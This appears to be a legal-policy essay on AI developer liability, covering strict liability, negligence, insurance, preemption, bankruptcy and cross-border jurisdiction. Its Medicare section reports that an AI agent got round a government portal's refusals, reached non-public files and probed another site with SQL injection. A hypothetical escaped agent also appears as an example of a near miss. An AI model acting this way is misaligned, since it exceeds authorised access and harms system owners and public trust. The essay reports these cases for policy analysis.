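A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from versions that other people have modified. If it published the weights in March 2027 and a gang used a modified copy to attack hospitals in April 2032, this rule would not apply.

Supporters can argue that the developer chose to give up control and should bear the consequences. The time limit lets an insurer estimate the risk, and newer models will usually have overtaken a five-year-old one. But a model that can help design a pathogen may still be dangerous after five years. Developers can reply that they should not be liable for changes they could neither see nor stop, and that the rule would discourage releases that also help defenders, as one helped Hugging Face.

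The foreseeability condition also brings back some of the uncertainty that strict liability is supposed to remove. Lawyers would argue about what the developer should have expected years earlier. It is unclear whether the rule limits a publisher's liability at all, because the Act separately makes frontier developers liable for "all" catastrophic harm. A drafter who wants the five-year limit to protect publishers should state that it overrides the general rule. Alternatively, the drafter could drop the limit and reduce liability for developers that tested for the relevant danger before release.

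### The indemnity ban and insurance

A developer could undo much of the Act with contracts that require its customers to reimburse it for damages. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The Act therefore voids any term that requires anyone except another frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act.

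An insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify, and the ban on such promises has no exception for insurers. Read literally, the ban would void the policy meant to pay the victims. A court might avoid this result, but an insurer would be unwise to depend on that. A short exemption for insurance and similar financial guarantees would solve the problem.

A legislature could also limit the ban to contracts with small businesses and consumers. A bank that runs its own agents may be well placed to take on some of the risk in return for a lower price, and victims would be no worse off as long as they could still collect from the developer. The Paris Convention allows nuclear operators and their suppliers to make this kind of arrangement. But under a limited ban, smaller customers without much bargaining power might have to accept such terms too.

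### A "violation" of a section that forbids nothing

Section 7 lets a person sue if she suffers catastrophic harm "from a violation" of section 5. But section 5 only states who must pay and does not prohibit anything, so a developer could argue that nobody can violate it. A court would probably treat causing the catastrophe as the violation, because otherwise no victim could sue. The definition of catastrophic harm also requires 100 deaths, so it is unclear what it means for one person to suffer it. A better clause would let anyone sue for a loss that section 5 makes a developer liable for.

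The problem is more serious for civil penalties, which the state attorney general can seek. Courts tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, and due process requires fair warning of what the law forbids. The amounts are also odd, because penalties are capped at $5 million per violation unless the harm involves critical infrastructure. A blackout that killed nobody could therefore bring an unlimited penalty, while a model that caused 1,000 deaths might bring a single $5 million penalty on top of damages.

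The attorney general can also ask for an injunction, but probably not before the catastrophe, because there is no violation until then. One solution is to add duties that a company can breach, such as testing its models and reporting incidents, and attach the penalties to those. Liability under a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy similarly depends on a failure to limit hacking skills, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

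Another option is to give the government a separate power to act early. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model, with a judge's approval, if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damages.

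### Bills that would protect developers

The Illinois bill uses almost the same thresholds as the ARCH Act, but to shield AI developers from liability rather than impose it. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026 and that OpenAI backed it. The bill covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

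A developer would not be liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a security check, and its agent shuts down ventilators in several hospitals. If 99 patients die and nobody else is seriously hurt, their families can sue for negligence, but if 100 die, the developer may be immune. The bill could therefore have the absurd effect of making a careless company better off because one more person died.

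Supporters of the bill can argue that a company cannot insure against unlimited claims, and that immunity would give it a reason to publish its safety plans and let outsiders test its models. But the conditions for immunity are weak. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and security, and the company can redact sensitive parts. The bill requires the company to follow the protocol only before release, so it might keep its immunity even if it ignored warnings afterwards, unless doing so was reckless.

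The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Lawmakers passed a different bill, which requires third-party audits from 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so it gives victims no new right to sue.

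Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a more demanding exchange in 2025. Government-licensed private bodies would set safety standards and certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball worried that juries would make policy unpredictably and after the fact, and thought specialist bodies could update their standards as the technology changed.

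Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. The government could revoke a lenient body's licence, but it would need enough expertise to notice the leniency, and someone harmed by the misuse of a certified model might have nobody to sue who could pay. Ball kept a role for tort law in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a draft federal bill to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way to govern AI, combined with a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

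An earlier version of California's SB 813 offered a similar exchange, in which certification could have protected a developer in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on September 9, 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, but developers do not have to hire one, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

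Depending on what it finds, an audit may help a developer defend against a negligence claim or help the victim prove one. The findings would not matter much under a strict liability statute, where care is not a defence. A legislature that wanted to encourage audits could cap the damages audited developers owe, or hold them liable only for negligence, but either would shift some of the loss back to victims.

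### When federal law overrides the state

Congress can override, or "preempt", a state statute by saying so or by passing a law that conflicts with it. Federal regulation of an industry does not always prevent state liability. In 1984, the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under Oklahoma law for the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, even though the federal government regulates nuclear safety. But in 2000, the Court blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices.

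An executive order normally cannot override state law unless Congress authorizes it. President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. The order can still put pressure on states. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI Act before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

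The administration also favors liability, at least in principle. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules. The ARCH Act is both a liability law and a new rule, so it is hard to predict whether the Justice Department would challenge it.

Congress has not yet agreed on a statute. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Three later proposals would affect a state strict liability law differently:

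- **Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft** would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but allow states to give greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A state could argue that strict liability is greater protection than a duty of care.
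- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants to let stricter state laws survive.
- **The CLAIM Act**, a House draft that Trahan released on October 7, 2026, would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue. If it passed, a state would need a statute of its own mainly for victims or losses that the federal law did not cover.

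A rule about who pays for a catastrophe is probably outside the FRONTIER Act's three areas, but a duty to report incidents is inside one of them. Under the bill's original form, a drafter who added such a duty to fix the ARCH Act's "violation" problem could lose that part of the statute. The drafter should therefore put the liability rule in a separate section, so that it can survive if the reporting duty does not.

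Industry groups want a single national rule because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest state could determine what developers pay for mistakes nationwide. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, replies that states acted because Congress did not. He also objects to blocking state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

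The Federal Arbitration Act may already preempt part of the ARCH Act. That part overrides contract terms that require arbitration, which the federal law generally stops states from doing. The problem affects customers who accepted such terms, but not bystanders who never agreed to them.

### Models that already exist

The ARCH Act would take effect 90 days after enactment, though that number is also in brackets. It does not specify whether it applies when a model released before that date causes a catastrophe after it. American courts generally presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless the legislature has clearly said so. The developer would argue that training and releasing the model were past conduct, and the victim would answer that the harm happened after the law took effect.

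The victim's argument is stronger if the developer still runs the model on its own servers, because it could have switched the model off when the law changed, and much weaker if the developer published the weights years earlier and can no longer withdraw them. Strict liability cannot make that developer more careful about a past decision, but a damages award could still compensate the victims.

A legislature can sometimes impose civil liability for past conduct if it does so clearly. In 1976, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay for black lung disease in miners who had already left the industry. In 1998, however, it held that a 1992 law could not constitutionally make a company that had left coal mining in 1965 pay for retired miners' health care. Some state constitutions, including those of Ohio and Texas, also restrict retroactive laws. The safest rule would cover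 harm after the effective date from any model that its developer still operates, but cover open weights only if the developer published them after that date.

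## Making sure the developer can pay

A statute can make a developer liable for billions of dollars, but victims can collect only what the developer and its insurers have. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court may award. A judgment-proof developer also has less reason to be careful.

### The judgment-proof problem and activity levels

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. He therefore spends too little on safety. He may also take up an activity that is not worth its risk. For example, a utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

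He also has little reason to buy insurance. If he bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

Strict liability, unlike negligence, also discourages people from doing too much of a risky activity, which is why the blasting contractor chose to dig by machine. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) sets out this argument. An AI developer's activity level might be the number of agents it runs or hacking tests it carries out. The argument applies to common activities too, and *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) criticises courts for confining strict liability to rare ones. That restriction is the main obstacle to treating chatbots as abnormally dangerous.

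Weil uses activity levels to argue for strict liability for AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can also cover the decision to release a model at all. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer claimed that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. His negligence argument works well where a model should never have been released, but it is weaker on how much a developer uses a model, because a jury would struggle to call a developer careless for running 5,000 agents when 3,000 would have done.

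### A $20 billion catastrophe

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. A precaution costing $60 million a year would halve that chance and prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, so the developer should take it.

But this developer is worth only $7 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to lose 1% of $7 billion, or $70 million, without the precaution and $35 million with it. The precaution costs $60 million and would save the developer only $35 million, so the developer doesn't take it.

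Under negligence, a developer that buys the precaution owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. If the court judges care correctly, spending $60 million on the precaution removes the developer's whole expected loss of $70 million, so the developer buys it.

| Amount victims can collect | Saved by the precaution under strict liability | Saved by the precaution under negligence | Does the developer spend $60 million? |
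|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | No, under either rule |
| $7 billion | $35 million | $70 million | Only under negligence |
| $12 billion | $60 million | $120 million | Yes under negligence; breaks even under strict liability |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Yes, under both rules |

Strict liability works only if victims can collect at least $12 billion, whereas negligence works if they can collect at least $6 billion. Some developers could pay $12 billion, but others get most of their value from investors' hopes for their models, and a catastrophe could quickly destroy those hopes.

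Strict liability also has less effect on activity levels when the developer has too little money to pay for the harm. Suppose the developer could earn $80 million a year, after paying for precautions, from a second system with a 0.5% chance of the same catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, so the system is not worth running unless it also benefits other people. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so it runs the system. Under strict liability, a developer with $20 billion would not run it, but one with $7 billion expects to pay only $35 million, so it would.

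### When courts misjudge care

The advantage of negligence in this example depends on a court that always recognises carelessness. Suppose instead that victims can collect an amount *A*, that the court holds a careless developer liable with probability *d*, and that it wrongly holds a careful one liable with probability *e*. The precaution then saves the developer:

*A* × (1% × *d* − 0.5% × *e*)

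If the court is wrong one time in ten in each direction, the precaution saves the $7 billion developer $59.5 million, which is slightly too little to persuade it to take the precaution. If victims can prove carelessness only half the time, and the court never blames a careful developer, the saving falls to $35 million, the same as under strict liability. If carelessness is any harder to prove, strict liability gives the stronger incentive. Shavell (2018) gives the example of drivers who text because they think nobody could prove it. A developer that holds all the records of its own tests might reason the same way.

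Negligence also raises a problem of causation, because a victim normally has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented her injury. In the example, half of the catastrophes would have happened even with the precaution. If the court could identify those and excuse the developer from paying for them, the careless developer would expect to pay only $35 million, and negligence would lose its advantage. If victims had only the statistics, they might lose every time, because a 50% chance that the precaution would have prevented the injury is not "more likely than not".

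Ramakrishnan points out that courts have often relaxed the burden of proving causation when plaintiffs would have serious difficulty meeting it. If they did so here, the careless developer would again face the full $70 million. More generally, *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) disputes the usual view that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability.

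Ramakrishnan himself treats insolvency as a reason to prefer negligence for the worst AI risks. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. He adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its managers that good safety practices offer some protection from ruin, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

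A second example in his article shows how far this argument can go. A developer with $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes:

- a basic one for $10 million, which leaves a 1% risk;
- an advanced one for $50 million, which leaves 0.5%;
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which leaves 0.1%.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. On these figures, he is right about the advanced programme. But a developer with the basic programme can expect to lose at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. It would not pay another $190 million for the comprehensive programme to avoid that loss, however accurate the court was. Society would be better off if it did, because the comprehensive programme prevents $1.8 billion more expected harm than the basic one.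 For negligence to work, less money has to be available to pay damages than under strict liability, but still a lot.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require every frontier developer to insure against the damage it might cause. In the example, a full $20 billion policy would cost about $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would buy the precaution to get the lower premium. Under strict liability, it would also drop the second system, because the $100 million premium would exceed the $80 million the system earns.

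Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see whether the developer is being careful. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make matters worse. An uninsured developer with $7 billion would pay $20 million for a precaution that halved the risk, because it would save $35 million in expected liability. A fully insured developer whose premium did not change would save nothing. An insurer can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but it is much harder to check whether engineers took a model's warning signs seriously.

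A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. In AI, it would also favour the largest companies.

Insurers are offering far less than $20 billion. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, also wrote optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A company that deploys a chatbot should therefore check its renewal documents, because its ordinary policy may no longer cover what the chatbot does.

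Specialist firms have started to fill the gap on a small scale. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, has advertised limits of about $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, has advertised coverage of up to $50 million for losses caused by AI agents. It also audits its customers against its own safety standard. Such audits could help with Shavell's problem of unseen care, at least for companies that deploy AI.

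OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, according to another Financial Times report in October 2025, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fortieth of the $12 billion the developer in the example would need under strict liability. Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which suggests that a law requiring full insurance might stop frontier development. Some supporters of strict liability would accept that result, but a legislature should choose it openly.

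### Pooled industry funds

Developers could help pay for the harm from each other's catastrophes, as American reactor owners and the companies that receive oil by sea do. If the developer at fault paid $7 billion and five rivals each paid $2.6 billion, the victims would receive the full $20 billion.

The pool would not directly make the developer at fault more careful, because that developer would still lose only its own $7 billion. But its rivals would have a reason to watch it. Together they would expect to pay $130 million a year towards its catastrophe, and the precaution would save them $65 million of that, slightly more than it costs. They could reasonably make the precaution a condition of membership. But they would need to inspect a competitor's most secret work to enforce it, and a careful developer would resent paying for a careless one.

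A pool could also fail just when victims need it. The reactor owners' system assumes that the other reactors keep earning money after an accident, which is not certain. All of Japan's reactors were idle by May 2012, a little over a year after Fukushima. If an AI catastrophe led governments to switch off similar models everywhere, the developer's rivals might be unable to pay too. A fund that developers paid into beforehand would avoid this, although it would tie up a lot of money for an event that might never happen.

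### Caps on liability

A cap on liability makes it easier to insure a developer, because the insurer knows the most it might have to pay. Victims may also do better with a guaranteed $15 billion than with an unlimited claim against a company that has $7 billion.

A low liability cap creates the judgment-proof problem even for a rich company. If the law capped liability at $5 billion, a developer with $100 billion would decline the $60 million precaution under either rule. The cap would have to be at least $12 billion for strict liability to work in this example. The developer also has no financial reason to reduce damage above the cap.

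### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that is a warning of a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the risk taken, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

Under strict liability, the $7 billion developer in the example would not pay for $13 billion of the possible loss, or $130 million a year in expected harm. If a near miss, such as an agent escaping from a test and doing $10 million of damage, has a 10% chance of happening each year, a court could make up the difference by adding $1.3 billion in punitive damages to each award. If the precaution also halved the chance of a near miss, it would save the developer an expected $65 million a year in punitive damages on top of the original $35 million, so the developer would buy it.

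If the precaution prevented catastrophes but not near misses, the saving would stay at $35 million and the developer would decline to take it. It might instead spend money on preventing small, visible accidents that have little to do with the catastrophe, or on concealing them. Weil would therefore tie the award to how closely the two risks are connected, but the court would need good evidence of that connection and would need to know how likely the catastrophe was. If experts disagreed about whether the chance was 1% or 0.1%, the correct award could be $1.3 billion or $130 million.

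American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process, and this one would be 130 times that compensation. In 2007, it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's supporters can argue that the award charges for a risk and does not punish past harm to strangers, but they would probably have to win that argument in the Supreme Court. A legislature could instead set a fee for dangerous incidents, payable to the government.

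The proposal matters most for catastrophes that would kill everyone. Nobody could sue afterward, so ordinary damages cannot deter such a catastrophe under negligence or strict liability. Compulsory insurance would not help either, because an insurer that will never receive a claim has no reason to charge for the risk.

Punitive damages for near misses would at least charge the developer something, but it would be judgment-proof against those too. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of that would mean $80 billion of expected harm a year, and with near misses as frequent as before, each would call for an award of $800 billion. A government that takes this risk seriously would have to regulate developers directly. Shavell notes that regulation can require precautions even from companies with no money,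 but does not make them pay for the harm they are still likely to cause.

### Parent companies and other deep pockets

A large company can put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. American courts normally treat the parent and the subsidiary as separate, but they will "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay if it has seriously abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1998 that owning a polluting subsidiary does not by itself make a parent liable under the main federal clean-up law, although a parent that helps run the polluting plant can be liable for its own conduct.

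A strict liability statute could make controlling companies liable even if they haven't abused the corporate form. Shavell thinks this reduces risk if the company held liable has enough money at stake and can control the one that causes harm. But an investor might avoid liability by staying out of safety decisions, even if it knew more about safety than the developer. An independent startup has no parent company to sue. A victim's best alternative may be to sue companies that license the startup's technology or supply its computing, but the victim would have to show that those companies were themselves responsible.

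### Character's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Under Chapter 11, a company can keep operating while it sells its assets or reorganises its debts. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff.

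On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its app, brand and models, with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of that is in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million, so the two sales would bring in $44.7 million. They still needed a judge's approval. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that on December 3, states opposed to the sales asked for a week's delay.

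Character's bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company, and a family with a claim must register it with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. A claim for injury or death is normally unsecured, so lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. Suppose these took $14.7 million of the cash, leaving $30 million for the remaining creditors, who were owed $90 million. Each would receive a third of what it was owed, so a family with an agreed settlement of $3 million would receive $1 million. Character had reached preliminary settlements with five families by its first hearing, but any it has not yet paid may be reduced in the same way.

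The buyer will probably not make up the difference, because bankruptcy courts usually let buyers take a company's assets free of old claims. The family can still sue other defendants, such as Google, which licensed Character's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a Chapter 11 plan cannot release such defendants from victims' claims without the victims' consent. A plaintiff's lawyer should therefore name every responsible company early and find out what insurance each one has.

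States can usually continue lawsuits to stop harmful practices during a developer's bankruptcy, but they cannot collect penalties outside it. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, Delaware joined a coalition that asked the court to protect children who use the app (State of Delaware News, *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). The company has since said that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects the children's privacy but may lower the sale price, leaving less money for families with claims.

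Chatbot companies may have little to sell besides their AI assets. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that these assets may be worth little in bankruptcy if intellectual property law does not protect them, and that privacy rules may limit what a buyer can do with them. Other claimants already face a similar problem. Voice actors were suing the voice-generation company Lovo when it filed for Chapter 7, under which a trustee sells the company's assets and shares out the money among its creditors (Sullivan, *AI Voice Co. Files Ch. 7 Amid Actors' Copyright Suit*, 2026).

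## Deciding whether a law reaches conduct abroad

Even when a developer can pay damages, victims need a law that covers what it did. The statute they rely on may not apply if the developer acted in one country and caused harm in another. Australia faced this problem after an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a government website in June 2026.

### The Medicare incident

Researchers use the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to look up figures on claims and spending. On June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused some of the model's requests, and the model found a way around this. The model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

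Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that his government heard nothing until September 10, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI sent its warning to a general inbox that is checked only once a day.

Whether the agent hacked anything is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password. Three days later, OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead said "not directed to" when he apologised to Australian lawmakers on October 6.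 He conceded less than the company had, because hacking offences usually depend on authorisation.

The agent may also have visited three other Australian sites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called those visits "entirely normal". However, Martin says Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents linked to OpenAI had probed one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, in May and June. The agents' techniques included SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a website's input.

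### Grounds for making law

International law recognises five main grounds on which a state can regulate conduct:

- **Territory:** The conduct begins or ends in the state. If someone fires a rifle across a border, both countries can claim this ground.
- **Nationality:** The person or company belongs to the state, wherever it acts.
- **Effects:** Foreign conduct has a substantial effect inside the state.
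- **Protection of the state:** Foreign conduct threatens the state's security or basic functions, as forging its passports does.
- **Universal jurisdiction:** Any state may punish a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, wherever they happen.

Some states also claim jurisdiction because the victim is one of their nationals, which is more controversial. Ordinary hacking isn't subject to universal jurisdiction. An attack on a defence network would probably justify jurisdiction on the protective ground, but reading health statistics probably would not.

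The classic case on these limits arose from a 1926 collision in international waters, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey by its president's casting vote after the judges split six to six.

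The court said that a state may apply its laws to conduct abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it, and France had not found such a rule. The court also treated the Turkish ship like Turkish territory, so in law the deaths had happened in Turkey. Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, and many lawyers now think a state needs a genuine connection to conduct abroad before it can apply its laws to it. The court also confirmed that a state may not enforce its laws in another state's territory without that state's consent.

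American judges developed the effects ground in an antitrust case, *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. Foreign producers had agreed, through a Swiss company, to limit how much aluminium they made. Judge Learned Hand held that American law covered the agreement if the producers meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did affect them. Other governments resented this rule for decades, and Australia passed laws to resist American antitrust claims over uranium.

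Hand's version fits accidents badly because it requires intent, and OpenAI did not mean to affect Australia. Newer American statements of the rule require a substantial effect but not always an intended one. Even this looser version might not help Australia much, because its government has called the consequences of the Medicare incident minor. Territory is a safer basis for jurisdiction because the agent reached files on computers that were presumably in Australia.

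### The American presumption against extraterritoriality

A legislature may have the power to regulate conduct abroad and not use it. American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States. Since *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), they have applied this presumption in two steps:

1. Has Congress clearly indicated that the provision applies abroad? If so, it applies as far as its text allows.
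2. If not, does the case involve a domestic application of the provision? The court identifies the provision's "focus" and asks whether the conduct relevant to it took place in the United States.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a group of Australian investors lost at the second step. They claimed that managers at the bank's Florida subsidiary had falsified figures. Part of the alleged fraud took place in the United States, but the Supreme Court held that the securities law focuses on purchases and sales, and the investors had bought the bank's shares in Australia.

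In *RJR Nabisco*, European governments accused an American tobacco company of taking part in a money-laundering scheme. The Court held that the federal racketeering statute could cover foreign crimes, because Congress had included some crimes that plainly happen abroad. But it applied the presumption against extending statutes abroad again to the section that lets private victims sue for damages. That section's phrase "any person injured" was not clear enough to include injuries suffered abroad.

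*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) concerned European companies that sold copies of an American firm's remote controls, mostly in Europe. A jury had awarded the American firm about $96 million. The Supreme Court sent the case back. Five justices held that the relevant conduct must take place in the United States and that effects there are not enough. The other four would have asked whether American consumers were likely to be confused.

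Suppose Congress made developers liable for "harm caused by training or operating a frontier model" and said nothing about foreign conduct. A developer trains and runs its model abroad, and the model's agent shuts down a hospital in Ohio. The developer would cite *Abitron* and argue that all the relevant conduct was foreign. The hospital could answer that the agent had operated on computers in Ohio. That argument might succeed, but a victim should not have to depend on it.

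If an American developer trained an agent in California and the agent shut down a hospital in Sydney, the training would look like domestic conduct, but the developer would cite *RJR Nabisco* to argue that private plaintiffs must show an injury in the United States.

### What a drafter has to write

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, is a good model for the first step. Since 2001, its definition of a protected computer has included "a computer located outside the United States" if its use affects American interstate or foreign commerce or communication. This wording makes it clear that Congress meant to cover foreign machines, and the commerce condition requires a link to the United States.

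The statute is less clear about private lawsuits. It allows "any person" who suffers damage or loss to sue, which is much like the wording the Supreme Court found insufficient in *RJR Nabisco*. In 2018, a federal judge in Seattle nevertheless let the Irish airline Ryanair pursue a claim under the statute against Expedia, but that decision does not bind other courts.

A federal strict liability statute could avoid both arguments with a clause like this:

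> This section applies to a developer anywhere in the world if its model causes harm in the United States, or if the developer trained, tested or operated the model in the United States and that activity contributed to the harm. A person may recover damages under this section whether the injury occurred inside or outside the United States.

If Congress did not want foreign victims in American courts, it could limit the second sentence to injuries in the United States.

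A clause extending the law to conduct abroad should go in the section that creates liability. *Morrison* held that a statute's geographical reach concerns what the law prohibits, not a court's power to hear the case. Less than a month later, Congress tried to restore the government's power to pursue some foreign securities frauds, but it put the new language in a section about the courts' jurisdiction. In 2019, an appeals court gave effect to what Congress evidently meant, after litigation that better placement would have avoided.

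### Limits on a single American state

The Constitution places further limits on the reach of state laws. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere, so farmers in other states pay most of the cost of complying. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), they argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders.

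The Supreme Court rejected that rule and upheld the dismissal of the pork producers' case. California was regulating what people sold in California, and many valid state laws affect other states. A developer would therefore struggle to defeat a strict liability law just by showing that the law made training models elsewhere more expensive. The developer could still challenge a law that favoured local developers or directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. It could also argue that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed the local benefits, but the pork producers made that argument and lost.

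Punishing a company for conduct in other states raises a separate problem. Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, bought a new BMW and later learned that the company had repainted it without telling him. The jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, apparently after counting similar sales in other states. Alabama's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court found that amount still excessive and said that Alabama could not punish BMW in order to change what it lawfully did elsewhere. A state attorney general who sought penalties for every copy of a model used in other states would face the same objection.

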